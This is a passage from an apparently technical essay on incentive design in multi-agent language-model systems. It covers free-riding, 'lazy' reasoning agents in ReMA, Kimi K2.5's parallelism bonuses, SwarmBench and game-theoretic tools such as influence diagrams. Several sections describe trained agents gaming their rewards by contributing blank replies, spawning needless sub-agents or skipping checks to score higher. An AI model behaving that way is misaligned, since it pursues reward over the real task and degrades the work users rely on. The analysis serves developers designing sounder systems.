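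Developers of game-playing programs deliberately accept imperfect recall because forgetting details makes a very large game smaller. Conitzer gives poker programs as an example. Clearing a language model's context involves a similar tradeoff, since the model has less to read in each run but the developer has to plan more carefully what passes from one run to the next.

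## Reward terms that shift work between agents

One remedy for conflicting local objectives is to give every component the system's score instead. In the source-checking game, this would make checking the better choice for both sub-agents. But because a shared reward doesn't depend on who did the work, it encourages free-riding, which means sharing in the reward while contributing little. For example, if the writer can produce a good report from poor notes, the sub-agent that took the notes scores as well as it would have with good ones.

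### Holmström's result on teams

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that free-riding is unavoidable when a team divides up exactly what it produces. Suppose team members A and B put in efforts a and b, which cost them c_A(a) and c_B(b) and together produce output worth x(a, b). Only the output is visible, so any rule for dividing it can depend only on x. A gets s_A(x), B gets s_B(x), and the two shares always add up to x.

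For the team as a whole, A should keep working until a little more effort adds only as much output as it costs:

∂x/∂a = c_A′(a).

But A compares the cost with its own share of the extra output, so it stops where

s_A′(x) · ∂x/∂a = c_A′(a).

Both equations can hold only if s_A′(x) = 1, meaning A receives all of any small increase in output. The same reasoning for B requires s_B′(x) = 1. But because the shares add up to x, s_A′(x) + s_B′(x) = 1, so the two derivatives can't both equal 1. This derivation assumes the shares change smoothly with output, but Holmström proved the result for other rules too.

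For example, suppose each minute that A or B spends checking sources adds 12 points to a report's score, and m minutes of checking subtract m² points from the checker's own reward. Their combined total is highest when each checks for 6 minutes, which yields 72 points (a score of 144 minus 72 in penalties). If they split the score evenly, an extra minute brings the checker only 6 points, so each stops after 3 minutes and the total is 54. With n components and equal shares, each stops after 6/n minutes.

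Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who can withhold the output. The outsider could give A and B 72 points each if the output reaches 144, and nothing otherwise. Checking for 6 minutes each is then an equilibrium, because a component that checks for less time loses its whole reward. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium. If B doesn't check at all, A would have to check for 12 minutes to earn 72 points, and would lose 144 points for the time spent.

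Holmström's most important assumption, that the shares add up to the output, usually fails for trained models. A developer can give out any number of reward points, so both components can receive the full score instead of half of it. Each component then gains all 12 points from an extra minute of its own checking, so it checks for 6 minutes. The problem returns if the developer divides the score by the number of components, or if the penalty for time is larger than the time is worth. With a penalty of 2m² instead of m², each component would again stop after 3 minutes.

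The assumption that nobody can observe effort is only partly true. A developer can read every message and count every token, but often can't tell whether a message helped. Training also discourages effort only if the developer penalises it or the training method has the same effect as a penalty.

Finally, Holmström's partners know how their effort affects the output, while a training algorithm has to estimate this from samples. A shared reward can therefore undervalue an agent's work as well as overvalue it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the example of a critical message that turns a 1,500-step run from a failure into a success but receives the same credit as routine messages.

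So if every component receives the full score and nobody penalises effort, Holmström's theorem gives no reason to expect free-riding. It can happen anyway.

### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an existing system in which two agents solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent (the "meta-thinking agent" in the paper) breaks the problem down and gives an instruction, a reasoning agent carries it out, and the two alternate until they reach an answer. Both agents use the same model weights and differ only in their prompts. The reward depends on the final answer, and training gives every turn the same credit.

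After training, the reasoning agent often left its replies blank, or copied or summarised the planning agent's message. This surprised Zhang and colleagues because the agents work in sequence. A blank reply gives the planning agent less to work with on its next turn, and one might expect this to discourage laziness.

To measure laziness, they made the model ignore one agent's message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant the ignored message had little causal influence. They then used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to compare four versions of the system built on a model with 7 billion parameters.

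| Version | MATH500 score | Influence of the reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 | Far below the planning agent's |
| ReMA training, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 | Closer to the planning agent's, but weaker than before training |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4 | Rises during training, as does the planning agent's |

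(The main results in the paper give 78.6 for the last version.)

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 amounts to three problems, which could easily be chance. Across seven sets of problems, ReMA training raised the average score from 50.2 to 52.0. But a single agent trained from the same model averaged 55.1, which is a better sign that something was wrong. The two-agent system beat the single agent only with Zhang and colleagues' changes, which brought its average to 58.4. Under the original training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and after about 150 training steps the system's reward did too.

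#### Division by the number of turns

ReMA's developers rewarded only the final answer, so the reward alone doesn't easily explain the laziness. Zhang and colleagues trace it to how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. The system makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is positive if it scores above the average for that question and negative if it scores below. Training then makes the text in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text in those with a negative advantage less likely. To stop long exchanges from dominating, the algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by T, its number of turns.

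Zhang and colleagues' theorem compares a short and a long exchange that start from the same point and earn the same reward. Let Z be the update that a given turn would cause before the division, so that the actual update is g = Z/T. With S for the short exchange and L for the long one, the ratio of the sizes of the two updates is

‖g_S‖ / ‖g_L‖ = (T_L / T_S) / κ, where κ = ‖Z_L‖ / ‖Z_S‖.

The short exchange therefore has a larger effect per turn whenever κ is less than T_L/T_S. If κ is 1, each turn in a successful two-turn exchange gets three times as much reinforcement as each turn in a successful six-turn exchange. Zhang and colleagues also found that, early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent had fewer turns than others, so reinforcing short exchanges would also reinforce blank replies.

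This explanation is incomplete because the theorem is about the size of an update, not its direction. Zhang and colleagues say that when a short and a long exchange both fail, the short one gets the smaller penalty, but their formula implies that it gets the larger one. Since the advantages for each question sum to zero, the extra reinforcement for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures should roughly cancel out if short and long exchanges succeed equally often. The division can amplify a preference for short exchanges if they already succeed more often, but it probably can't create that preference by itself.

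Experiments provide more direct evidence that the division matters. Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added two rewards, one for influence and one for useful restarts. They then undid one change at a time and tested the system on four sets of problems.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With the division restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
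| Without the influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 20.0 and 13.3 is two problems. But restoring the division lowered the score on all four sets, which is less likely to happen by chance. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't directly show how much of the laziness came from the division.

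The division was meant to correct a bias towards long exchanges, not to create an incentive. The reward had no penalty for extra turns, so a developer would have had to read the update rule to find anything like one. The laziness can't be a case of one model exploiting another, because both agents have the same weights.

#### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues reward messages during training for their influence, which they measure by deleting a message from the history and calculating how much the probability of the next message changes. The effect of a single deletion may depend more on the message's wording than on its content, so they average the effect over messages with a similar meaning in other attempts. Their formula as printed gives a helpful message a negative score, so either a sign is wrong or a later step reverses the sign. Later methods that adjust rewards separately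 for each agent, or estimate each agent's contribution with Shapley values, belong in the discussion of changing objectives.

A message can be influential without being useful. If the reasoning agent makes a confident mistake and the planning agent builds on it, the mistake scores well for influence. Only the reward for the final answer penalizes it.

The restart reward addresses part of this problem. As the agents exchange more messages, the reasoning agent can get stuck on its own early errors, so Zhang and colleagues let it discard its previous replies and start again. They then check how removing those replies changes the probability of the final answer. A restart earns 1 point if the removal makes a right answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and loses 1 point if it does the opposite.

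### Penalties for idling

A developer who finds a lazy agent might penalise idling. Huang and colleagues describe the risk that agents with a shared reward and a penalty for idling will abandon their assigned roles and take whatever work is available.

Suppose a fact-checker has nothing to do until the writer finishes a draft. If the checker waits, it loses 2 points for idling. If it starts rewriting the writer's outline instead, it avoids the penalty, but the resulting confusion lowers the report's score by 1 point. The checker receives the full report score, so interfering leaves it 1 point better off than waiting. The user gets a worse report and no benefit, because the checker's waiting did no harm. Giving every component the full score doesn't prevent this, since the idling penalty applies only to the checker.

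Without such pressure, agents may stick to their roles too closely. Huang and colleagues report that agents with fixed roles generally followed them strictly and often failed to ask for clarification when they should have. The agents did worst when their tasks were moderately ambiguous. They could follow very clear assignments and adapt to very vague ones, but with partial instructions their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles. An idling penalty would be a risky way to make agents more flexible, because it rewards any activity, including activity that interferes with another agent's work.

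### Sending most of the work to one sub-agent

An orchestrator can also cause idleness by giving most of the work to one sub-agent. Suppose A succeeds on 70% of its tasks and B on 60%, and the developer scores the orchestrator on how many tasks succeed. The orchestrator then scores highest by sending everything to A. If the developer also trains each sub-agent on the tasks it receives, A might improve to 75%, while B stays at 60% without practice. B might have reached 85% with the same practice, but this would never show up in the orchestrator's results.

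This arrangement is stable because the orchestrator would lose by switching to B at its current level, and B has no tasks on which to improve its score. To reach the better outcome, the orchestrator would have to accept more failures for a while. Jensen and Lesser call this kind of situation blocking.

Concentrating the work also has drawbacks that a success score may not reflect. One sub-agent takes about ten times as long to answer ten questions as ten sub-agents working in parallel, and it has to fit all ten questions into one context window.

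In the extreme case, the orchestrator does all the work itself. Moonshot AI calls this "serial collapse" in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes how the company trained a model to delegate.

### Kimi K2.5's rewards for parallel work

Kimi K2.5 can orchestrate what Moonshot calls an agent swarm. It divides a task, creates sub-agents for the parts and runs them in parallel. According to Kimi's launch post, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

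During this stage of training, Moonshot updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot freezes their weights to avoid the credit assignment problem and keep training stable. This also prevents the feedback in the example above, because a sub-agent that gets more work doesn't improve as a result. But the orchestrator may adapt to these sub-agents' weaknesses and then do worse when Moonshot replaces them.

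For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The last term, r_perf, rewards the quality of the solution. The first, r_parallel, rewards creating sub-agents, and Moonshot added it to prevent serial collapse. An invented example shows why it might be necessary. Early in training, the orchestrator may score 0.5 on a hard task by working alone but only 0.4 by delegating, because it still divides tasks badly. It would then never get enough practice at delegating to improve. A bonus of 0.2 raises the score for delegating to 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps practising. If practice eventually raises its score for delegating to 0.7 without the bonus, it no longer needs the bonus to choose delegating over working alone.

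But r_parallel also rewards an orchestrator for starting dozens of sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks. It probably can't do this alone, because an orchestrator can also raise this share by assigning trivial subtasks.

Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the solution. Suppose that on an easy task the orchestrator scores 0.95 alone and 0.9 by delegating. With a bonus of 0.2, it earns more reward by creating sub-agents it doesn't need, but once the bonus is gone it earns more by working alone.

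#### Critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long the orchestrator can take, using a measure called critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes a number of steps S_main (usually one), and it may start a group of sub-agents, where sub-agent i takes S_sub,i steps. The measure counts only the slowest sub-agent in each group:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main + maxᵢ S_sub,i).

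If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents take 61 steps in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 20 steps each reduces the count to 21. Adding three more sub-agents that take 5 steps each does not change the count. The measure therefore rewards a balanced division of the work and gives no benefit for sub-agents that don't shorten the longest branch.

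It doesn't discourage those extra sub-agents either. Ten sub-agents that each take 40 steps to run the same search count the same as one. A limit on critical steps therefore shifts work from the orchestrator, where every step counts, to sub-agents running alongside a slower one, where steps don't add to the total. This makes sense if the user cares only about waiting time, but the extra tokens still cost money.

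Even without the two bonuses, the limit keeps some pressure on the system to work in parallel. Moonshot describes critical steps as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. It also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its budget of steps and tool calls.

#### Results and missing details

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single agent running on the same model. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4 and the single agent 60.6. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot also claims the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests.

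Some of the improvement on BrowseComp may come from more context space rather than parallel work. A single agent that cleared its history whenever the history grew too long scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm gets a similar benefit because each sub-agent has its own context window and passes on only the relevant results. Moonshot describes the swarm as a way of managing context.

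Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to check how well the reward terms worked. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the company has not disclosed how quickly it reduced the bonuses, and has published too little about its optimiser, data and ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training. Without the schedule for reducing the bonuses, outsiders cannot tell whether parallel work kept rising after the bonuses had gone. If it did, this would suggest that the orchestrator had found parallel work useful, or at least necessary to stay within the limit on critical steps.

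The survey describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup over sequential work, whereas Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because an orchestrator can create sub-agents without saving any time.

#### A token target that outlasted its limit

In work on single models, Moonshot found that models trained under strict token budgets learned to reason briefly and kept doing so when they later had more tokens, even on problems that needed longer reasoning. Relaxing a token penalty or limit after training may therefore not undo its effects.

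*Kimi K2.5* describes Toggle, a method that alternates between two phases. In one phase, a right answer earns its reward only if it fits within a token budget, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of earlier right answers to the same problem. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. The other phase has no budget. Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and found that it reduced output length by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

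Much of the saving came from cutting repetitive reasoning, including repeated checks. When a model works alone, a check that doesn't change the answer wastes tokens. In a system like the source-checking game, the same check might help another component, but a token target based on one model's own accuracy would not reflect that benefit.

### Parallel work without saved time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, such as downloading large numbers of files and finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrators had to delegate because they couldn't use tools or answer the problems themselves. They all chose their sub-agents from the same pool of models.

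Gao and colleagues distinguish between the parallelism rate, which is the average number of sub-agents running at once, and the parallelism gain, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that saving time depends on avoiding unnecessary waiting and repeated work, not on how many sub-agents run at once.

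Kimi K2.5's high rate is to be expected from a model trained to work in parallel. But it came ninth out of ten for average accuracy, scoring 32.8, while GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator, scored 50.5. A developer therefore can't use the number of active sub-agents as a substitute for speed or accuracy. The result doesn't show that Moonshot's training failed, because the models differ in many other ways and SwarmBench doesn't use the software in which Moonshot trained the swarm.

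Parallelism gain would be a better target than parallelism rate, but an orchestrator trained to raise it could do so by duplicating work. If three sub-agents each spend 10 minutes on the same search, the work would have taken 30 minutes in sequence and actually takes 10, which gives a gain of 3 even though a single sub-agent would also have finished in 10 minutes. It would be safer to compare the actual time with the time a competent single agent needs for the whole task.

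Runs that cost more were also not consistently more accurate on five of the eight kinds of problem, including web search and writing long surveys.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Orchestrators were generally worst at combining the results. Moonshot's two temporary bonuses reward an orchestrator for creating sub-agents and for getting subtasks finished, so neither directly rewards combining the results well. Only r_perf does that, through a single score at the end of the run.

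## Writing down the game before deployment

Moonshot needed a second bonus to stop its orchestrator from earning the first one by creating useless sub-agents. A developer can catch some problems like this before running anything by writing down the game the components will play.

### Listing the incentives

The developer works through five questions:

1. What are the components? The list should include anything that someone trains, tunes or instructs separately, such as judges and routers. Two agents that share weights but have separate prompts count as two.
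2. What can each component change? It helps to name behaviours, such as skipping a check, because training and tuning select behaviours.
3. What does each component observe when it acts?
4. What raises or lowers its score?
5. Who else feels the effect of each behaviour?

For an invented version of the research assistant, the answers might begin like this:

| Component | Can change | Observes | Score depends on | Also affects |
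|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Number of sub-agents, wording of their tasks | The user's question | Finished reports, tokens | Every sub-agent's workload |
| Retriever | Number of passages | The query | Recall on labelled queries | Space in the other components' context windows |
| Sub-agent | Whether to check sources, whether to condense | Its task and the passages | Accepted answers, time, timeouts | Everyone who reads the shared history |
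| Writer | Length, choice of findings | The shared history | Readability, citations | The user |

An effect in the last column is an externality if it never changes the component's own score, as with the retriever's effect on context space.

Developers are most likely to leave something out when answering the fourth question. Suppose a developer scores a sub-agent only on accuracy but counts any run longer than 60 seconds as wrong. Without an extra check, the sub-agent always finishes in time and gets 80% of its answers right. With the check, 86% of its finished answers are right, but one run in ten times out, so its score falls to 77.4%. Tuning will remove the check even though nobody wrote a penalty for time. If the timeouts happen because another sub-agent fills the queue, that sub-agent's behaviour also belongs in the calculation.

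The test that decides which version to keep is also part of a component's objective, like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If a team trains a retriever on labelled queries but keeps the version that draws the fewest complaints, the list of the retriever's objectives should include minimizing complaints.

The lists show which components could gain at the expense of others. To find out whether any do, the developer needs scores for each combination of behaviours. These can be guessed, but estimating them from runs is better.

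### Drawing the game as an influence diagram

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, proposed a diagram that shows what each player sees and how one player affects another, which a payoff table leaves out. Decision nodes are the players' choices, utility nodes are the parts that add up to each player's score, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the player sees that variable before choosing. Any other arrow means that one variable influences another.

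In the context-window game, A and B each have a decision node with the options "condense" and "raw". Both decisions have arrows to a chance node called "crowding", which is the number of raw outputs in the history. A has two utility nodes, a delay penalty with an arrow only from A's decision and a crowding loss with an arrow from the crowding node. B has two utility nodes of its own, connected in the same way. There is no arrow between the two decisions because neither component sees the other's choice.

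Koller and Milch call B's decision strategically relevant to A's if A has to consider B's decision rule to find its own best one. Their test for this uses only the graph's arrows and relies on d-separation, a way to read off a graph whether learning one variable's value could tell you anything about another's, given what you already know. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of one cause, unless you already know the variable in the middle. It passes between two causes of one effect only if you know the effect. For example, a retriever's speed may be unrelated to a writer's, but if you know that the report was late, learning that the retriever was fast makes it more likely that the writer was slow. Known variables d-separate two others if no path between them lets information pass.

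To run the test, the developer adds a node for B's decision rule, with an arrow into B's decision. B's rule is relevant to A unless A's decision and observations d-separate the new node from A's utility nodes downstream of A's decision. Here an open path runs from B's rule through B's decision and the crowding to A's crowding loss, so B's rule is relevant to A. By symmetry, A's rule is relevant to B.

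*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) states that this test is sound and complete. Sound means that if one rule is relevant to another, the graph will show a link between them. Complete means that if the graph shows a link, some set of numbers would make it real, though the game's actual numbers may not. In the context-window game, for example, A does best by passing on raw text whatever B does, so A can ignore B's rule despite the open path. If the developer drew the graph correctly, a missing link therefore guarantees that one rule is not relevant to the other, but the developer has to look at the numbers to tell whether a link is real.

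Relevance may be one-way. The retriever in the table is scored on recall, which the writer cannot affect, so the developer can work out the retriever's best behaviour first and then the writer's. This makes the game easier to solve but not less harmful, since a retriever tuned for recall will still flood the writer's context window.

### Four incentives that a graph can rule out

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives graphical tests for four more specific questions about a single decision. To apply them to A, the developer has to hold B's behaviour fixed and treat it as part of A's environment.

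In this example, the number of passages the retriever returns determines the length of A's raw findings. A observes this length, and longer raw text causes more crowding. A also observes the user's subscription plan, but this doesn't affect A's score.

Everitt and colleagues first identify the observations that A can ignore. An observation is nonrequisite if A's decision and A's other observations d-separate it from A's utility nodes downstream of the decision, and requisite otherwise. The subscription plan is nonrequisite and the length is requisite. Removing the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the graph.

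A variable has value of information if A could score higher by seeing it before choosing. For a variable that is not downstream of A's decision, the graph allows this if and only if the variable would be requisite once the developer added an arrow from it to the decision. B's choice meets this condition because it affects crowding. But with the game's original numbers, A would pass raw text on whatever B chose, so seeing B's choice first would not raise A's score.

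A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy for A responds to changes in it. The graph allows one if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to A's decision. The number of passages has such a path, through the length. If a double-length raw output made each component lose 4 points instead of 2, A would do better to condense it and lose 3. Changing the retriever's settings could therefore change A's behaviour, even though A doesn't observe them. The subscription plan has no such path, so A has no incentive to treat users on different plans differently. Everitt and colleagues use this test for fairness. In their example, a model that predicts students' grades isn't given their race, but has an incentive to respond to it through their high school.

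A variable has value of control for A if A could score higher by choosing the variable's value. The graph allows this if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to one of A's utility nodes. B's choice has such a path. If both components are passing on raw text, A's score would rise from 6 points to 8 if A could make B condense.

But A cannot influence B's choice, which is why Everitt and colleagues add the instrumental control incentive. A has this incentive over a variable if it could change its own score by using its decision to influence that variable. The graph allows this if and only if a directed path runs from A's decision through the variable to one of A's utility nodes. Crowding lies on such a path, but B's choice does not. If B read A's output before choosing, an arrow would run from A's decision to B's, and B's choice would also lie on such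 a path.

*Agent Incentives* shows how a developer might remove such a path. A recommender scored on clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions if doing so makes their clicks more predictable. If it is instead scored on the clicks a separate model predicts users would have made with their original opinions, changing their opinions no longer raises the score. The incentive returns if the model does not predict those clicks correctly.

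*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes similar patterns for several decision-makers. In manipulation, one agent gets another to act as it wants by affecting the other's utility. In revealing or denying, an agent controls whether information reaches another agent, as when a sub-agent decides whether to mention its doubts to a writer.

None of Everitt and colleagues' four tests detects the main problem in the context-window game. A's raw text lowers B's score, but no arrow leads from B's score to A's, so A has no instrumental reason to lower it. The harm is a side effect, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive is meant to exclude side effects. A developer has to look for them separately, by tracing directed paths from each component's decision to the other components' utility nodes and to the system objective.

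Holding B fixed also leaves out B's reaction. Extra information never lowers the best score a single decision-maker can achieve, but Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that it can lower an agent's score when other agents know the agent has it. Suppose that, in the version of the context-window game where the history has room for one raw output, A passes on raw text and scores 10, while B condenses and scores 7. The developer then lets A see B's output before A chooses, and retunes both. If B passes on raw text, A will now condense, since that scores 7 rather than 6. B therefore switches to raw text and scores 10, while A drops to 7. Hammond, Fox and colleagues hope to extend the incentive tests to several agents but say that this is far from trivial.

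### Predicting the effect of a change

Causal games add causal meaning to Koller and Milch's diagrams, so that a developer can ask what would happen if the system were changed. The answer depends on whether the players can adapt to the change. In a post-policy intervention, the change comes after the players have chosen their policies, and those policies stay the same. If the players know about the change when they choose their policies, it is a pre-policy intervention. To represent this difference, causal games add nodes to the diagram for the decision rules and for the numbers that define the game, with arrows showing which of these each decision rule depends on.

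In the example with room for one raw output, suppose A passes on raw text and B condenses, for a total of 17. The developer then makes the software condense A's output automatically. If B keeps its old behaviour, both outputs are condensed and the total falls to 14. If the developer retunes B, it switches to raw text and the total returns to 17. Testing the system before B is retuned would therefore make the change look worse than it is.

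In Hammond, Fox and colleagues' case study of British home insurance, a ban meant to lower prices for renewing customers raises prices for everyone. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and then charged them more at renewal, so the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The model has two insurers and a customer who either finds switching easy or never switches. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244. After it, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other charges £250. The average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23.

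The ban backfires in the model because 28% of customers never switch, and switching costs the rest £38. An insurer that must set a single price earns more by overcharging the customers who stay than by competing for new ones. If the regulator also eliminates the switching costs, everyone pays £224 and the average benefit rises to £72. Hammond, Fox and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, so it is weak evidence about insurance, but it does show that a sensible-looking restriction can make things worse once everyone has adapted to it. In the diagram, the ban deletes the arrows that show the insurers know whose customer they are pricing for, much as a developer might hide an input from a component.

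*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to taxes and rewards, and to commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. A developer who freezes one component and then tunes the others commits the frozen component in this way, perhaps without meaning to. For example, in the version with room for only one raw output, if A is frozen while it passes on raw text, tuning will make B condense its output.

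### Solving the context-window game

In the original context-window game, the total score is 14 if both components condense and 12 in the only equilibrium, where both pass on raw text.

The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which here is 14/12, or about 1.17. With three components it is 21/12, or 1.75. With five, the total in equilibrium is zero and the ratio is undefined. A weakness of the ratio is that it also depends on points that don't affect incentives. Giving each of two components 10 extra points whatever they do would lower it to 34/32, or about 1.06. The difference between the two totals would stay at 2 points, so a developer should report it as well.

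The total must also measure what the developer wants. If the user doesn't care about delay, the 3-point penalties should not count as losses to the system. The best total is then 20 and the equilibrium total is still 12, which gives a ratio of about 1.67.

### Why convergence is no reassurance

Tuning changes one component at a time, and in some games this process always comes to rest. A game is an exact potential game if a single function P, defined over all combinations of behaviours, tracks every component's gains. Whenever component i switches from sᵢ′ to sᵢ while the others keep the behaviours s₋ᵢ,

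uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) = P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

An improvement path is a series of changes, each made by one component and raising that component's score. Yildiz (2024) states in *Potential Games* that P increases along every improvement path, and that in a finite game every such path that continues as long as possible ends at a Nash equilibrium.

The context-window game is an exact potential game, and its potential function P is the number of components that pass on raw text. This works because switching to raw text always raises both P and the component's own score by 1.

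| Raw outputs | Potential P | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |

The total equals 14 − P, so each improvement by one component lowers the total by the same amount. Suppose a developer starts with both components condensing and tunes A, then B. Each test shows a gain of 1 point for the component being tuned. After that, changing either component alone does not raise its score. The tuning has converged in two steps without a failed test, at the worst total in the game. Both components now score 6, down from 7 at the start, which the developer would notice only by comparing the final scores with the original ones.

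If every component received the system's score, that score would be the potential P, and each accepted change would raise it. The tuning could still stop at a poor combination, as with the two runs that both use prose when tables would be better. Other games have no potential. For example, the retailer's stock and cash agents can keep responding to each other forever, which would be impossible if every response raised P.

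### Small disagreements and large losses

The damage can be large even when the components agree about almost everything, as Conitzer's minimum-quality game shows. Two agents each choose a quality level, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. Each agent scores the overall quality plus a share of a 22-point bonus. The agent with the lower quality gets the whole bonus, or each gets 11 points if they tie. The agents therefore undercut each other in steps of 10 until both reach 0.

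The first step down, from 100 to 90, costs A 10 points of overall quality but gains it 11 points of bonus, so A comes out 1 point ahead. B then does best by undercutting A, and so on:

| A's quality | B's quality | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| 90 | 100 | 112 | 90 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 | 102 |
| 70 | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
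| 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Each move raises the score of the agent that makes it, but the combined score falls from 222 to 22. Both agents choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, since neither can then raise its score by switching. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible combined score divided by the combined score at equilibrium, is about 10.

A smaller bonus does not necessarily prevent undercutting. Undercutting by one step is worthwhile whenever half the bonus is larger than the step. If the agents can adjust their quality in steps of 1, a bonus of 2.2 points is enough to make each agent score 1.1 in equilibrium, although both could score 101.1. The bonus needed depends on the smallest available cut in quality, not on the total at stake. A language model can shorten an answer by a single sentence, so its steps may be very small.

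Noise might protect the good outcome for a while. The first cut gains A only 1 point out of 111, which a developer testing prompts on a few dozen tasks would probably miss. But once A has dropped to 90 for any reason, B gains 12 points by going to 80, and A then gains 12 by going to 70. Most later cuts are therefore much easier to detect and reward than the first. Conitzer also asks whether certain human cognitive limitations prevent such tragedies, and whether designers could or should reproduce them in AI agents.

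### Control and cooperation in delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways a group of agents can fail the people they act for, called principals. In a control failure, an agent doesn't act as its principal would want. In a cooperation failure, the agents work badly together, even if each serves its principal faithfully. A delegation game therefore has two sets of payoffs for each combination of actions, one for the agents and one for the principals.

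In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The cars' scores depend on speed and comfort, and each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does. Both take it, causing congestion, and their passengers get 2 and 3 points. But the first passenger likes the beachfront. If better control over the first car made it share that passenger's preferences, it would leave the motorway to the second car. This would solve the congestion and give the passengers 4 and 6 points, the best possible total.

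Sourbut and colleagues split both kinds of failure into problems of alignment and problems of capability. They measure individual alignment by putting the agent's and the principal's payoffs on a common scale and calculating how far apart they are. The alignment score is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Individual capability is the share of the attainable range that an agent achieves, given what the others do. For example, an agent that could score anywhere from 2 to 10 and scores 8 has a capability of 0.75. Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, and collective capability is the agents' ability to work together despite their differences.

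Perfect control of each agent does not guarantee a good joint outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two agents and two actions each, both agents have exactly their principals' preferences and respond perfectly, yet the loss at the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the full gap between everyone's worst result and everyone's best.

The framework gives each agent its own principal, whereas a developer is one principal with many agents. A developer can adapt it by treating the system objective as what every principal wants. Suppose the system objective is the total score, all outcomes count equally, and distance is Euclidean. Each component's alignment is then about 0.42 in the context-window game and 0.81 in Conitzer's game. A developer who checked only how well each local objective tracked the system objective would therefore worry more about the context-window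 game. But that game loses 14% of its best total, while Conitzer's game loses 90%. If Conitzer's game has steps of 1 and a bonus of 2.2, the correlation between an agent's score and the total rises above 0.99, while the loss grows to about 99%.

In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, Conitzer's agents fail at cooperation. Measuring cooperation requires knowing what the agents do together, so the alignment figures cannot replace an equilibrium analysis.

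### Actions that nobody listed

A game on paper contains only the behaviours its author thought of. Suppose the components in the context-window game can also cut their output off at a fixed length without reading it. This takes no time and crowds nothing out, but it often removes something the other component needs, which lowers the other's score by 5 points. A component that truncates avoids both the 3-point delay and the 2-point loss from its own raw text, so truncating is its best response whatever the other component does. In equilibrium, both truncate and score 5, for a total of 10, which is lower than the worst total of 12 in the original game.

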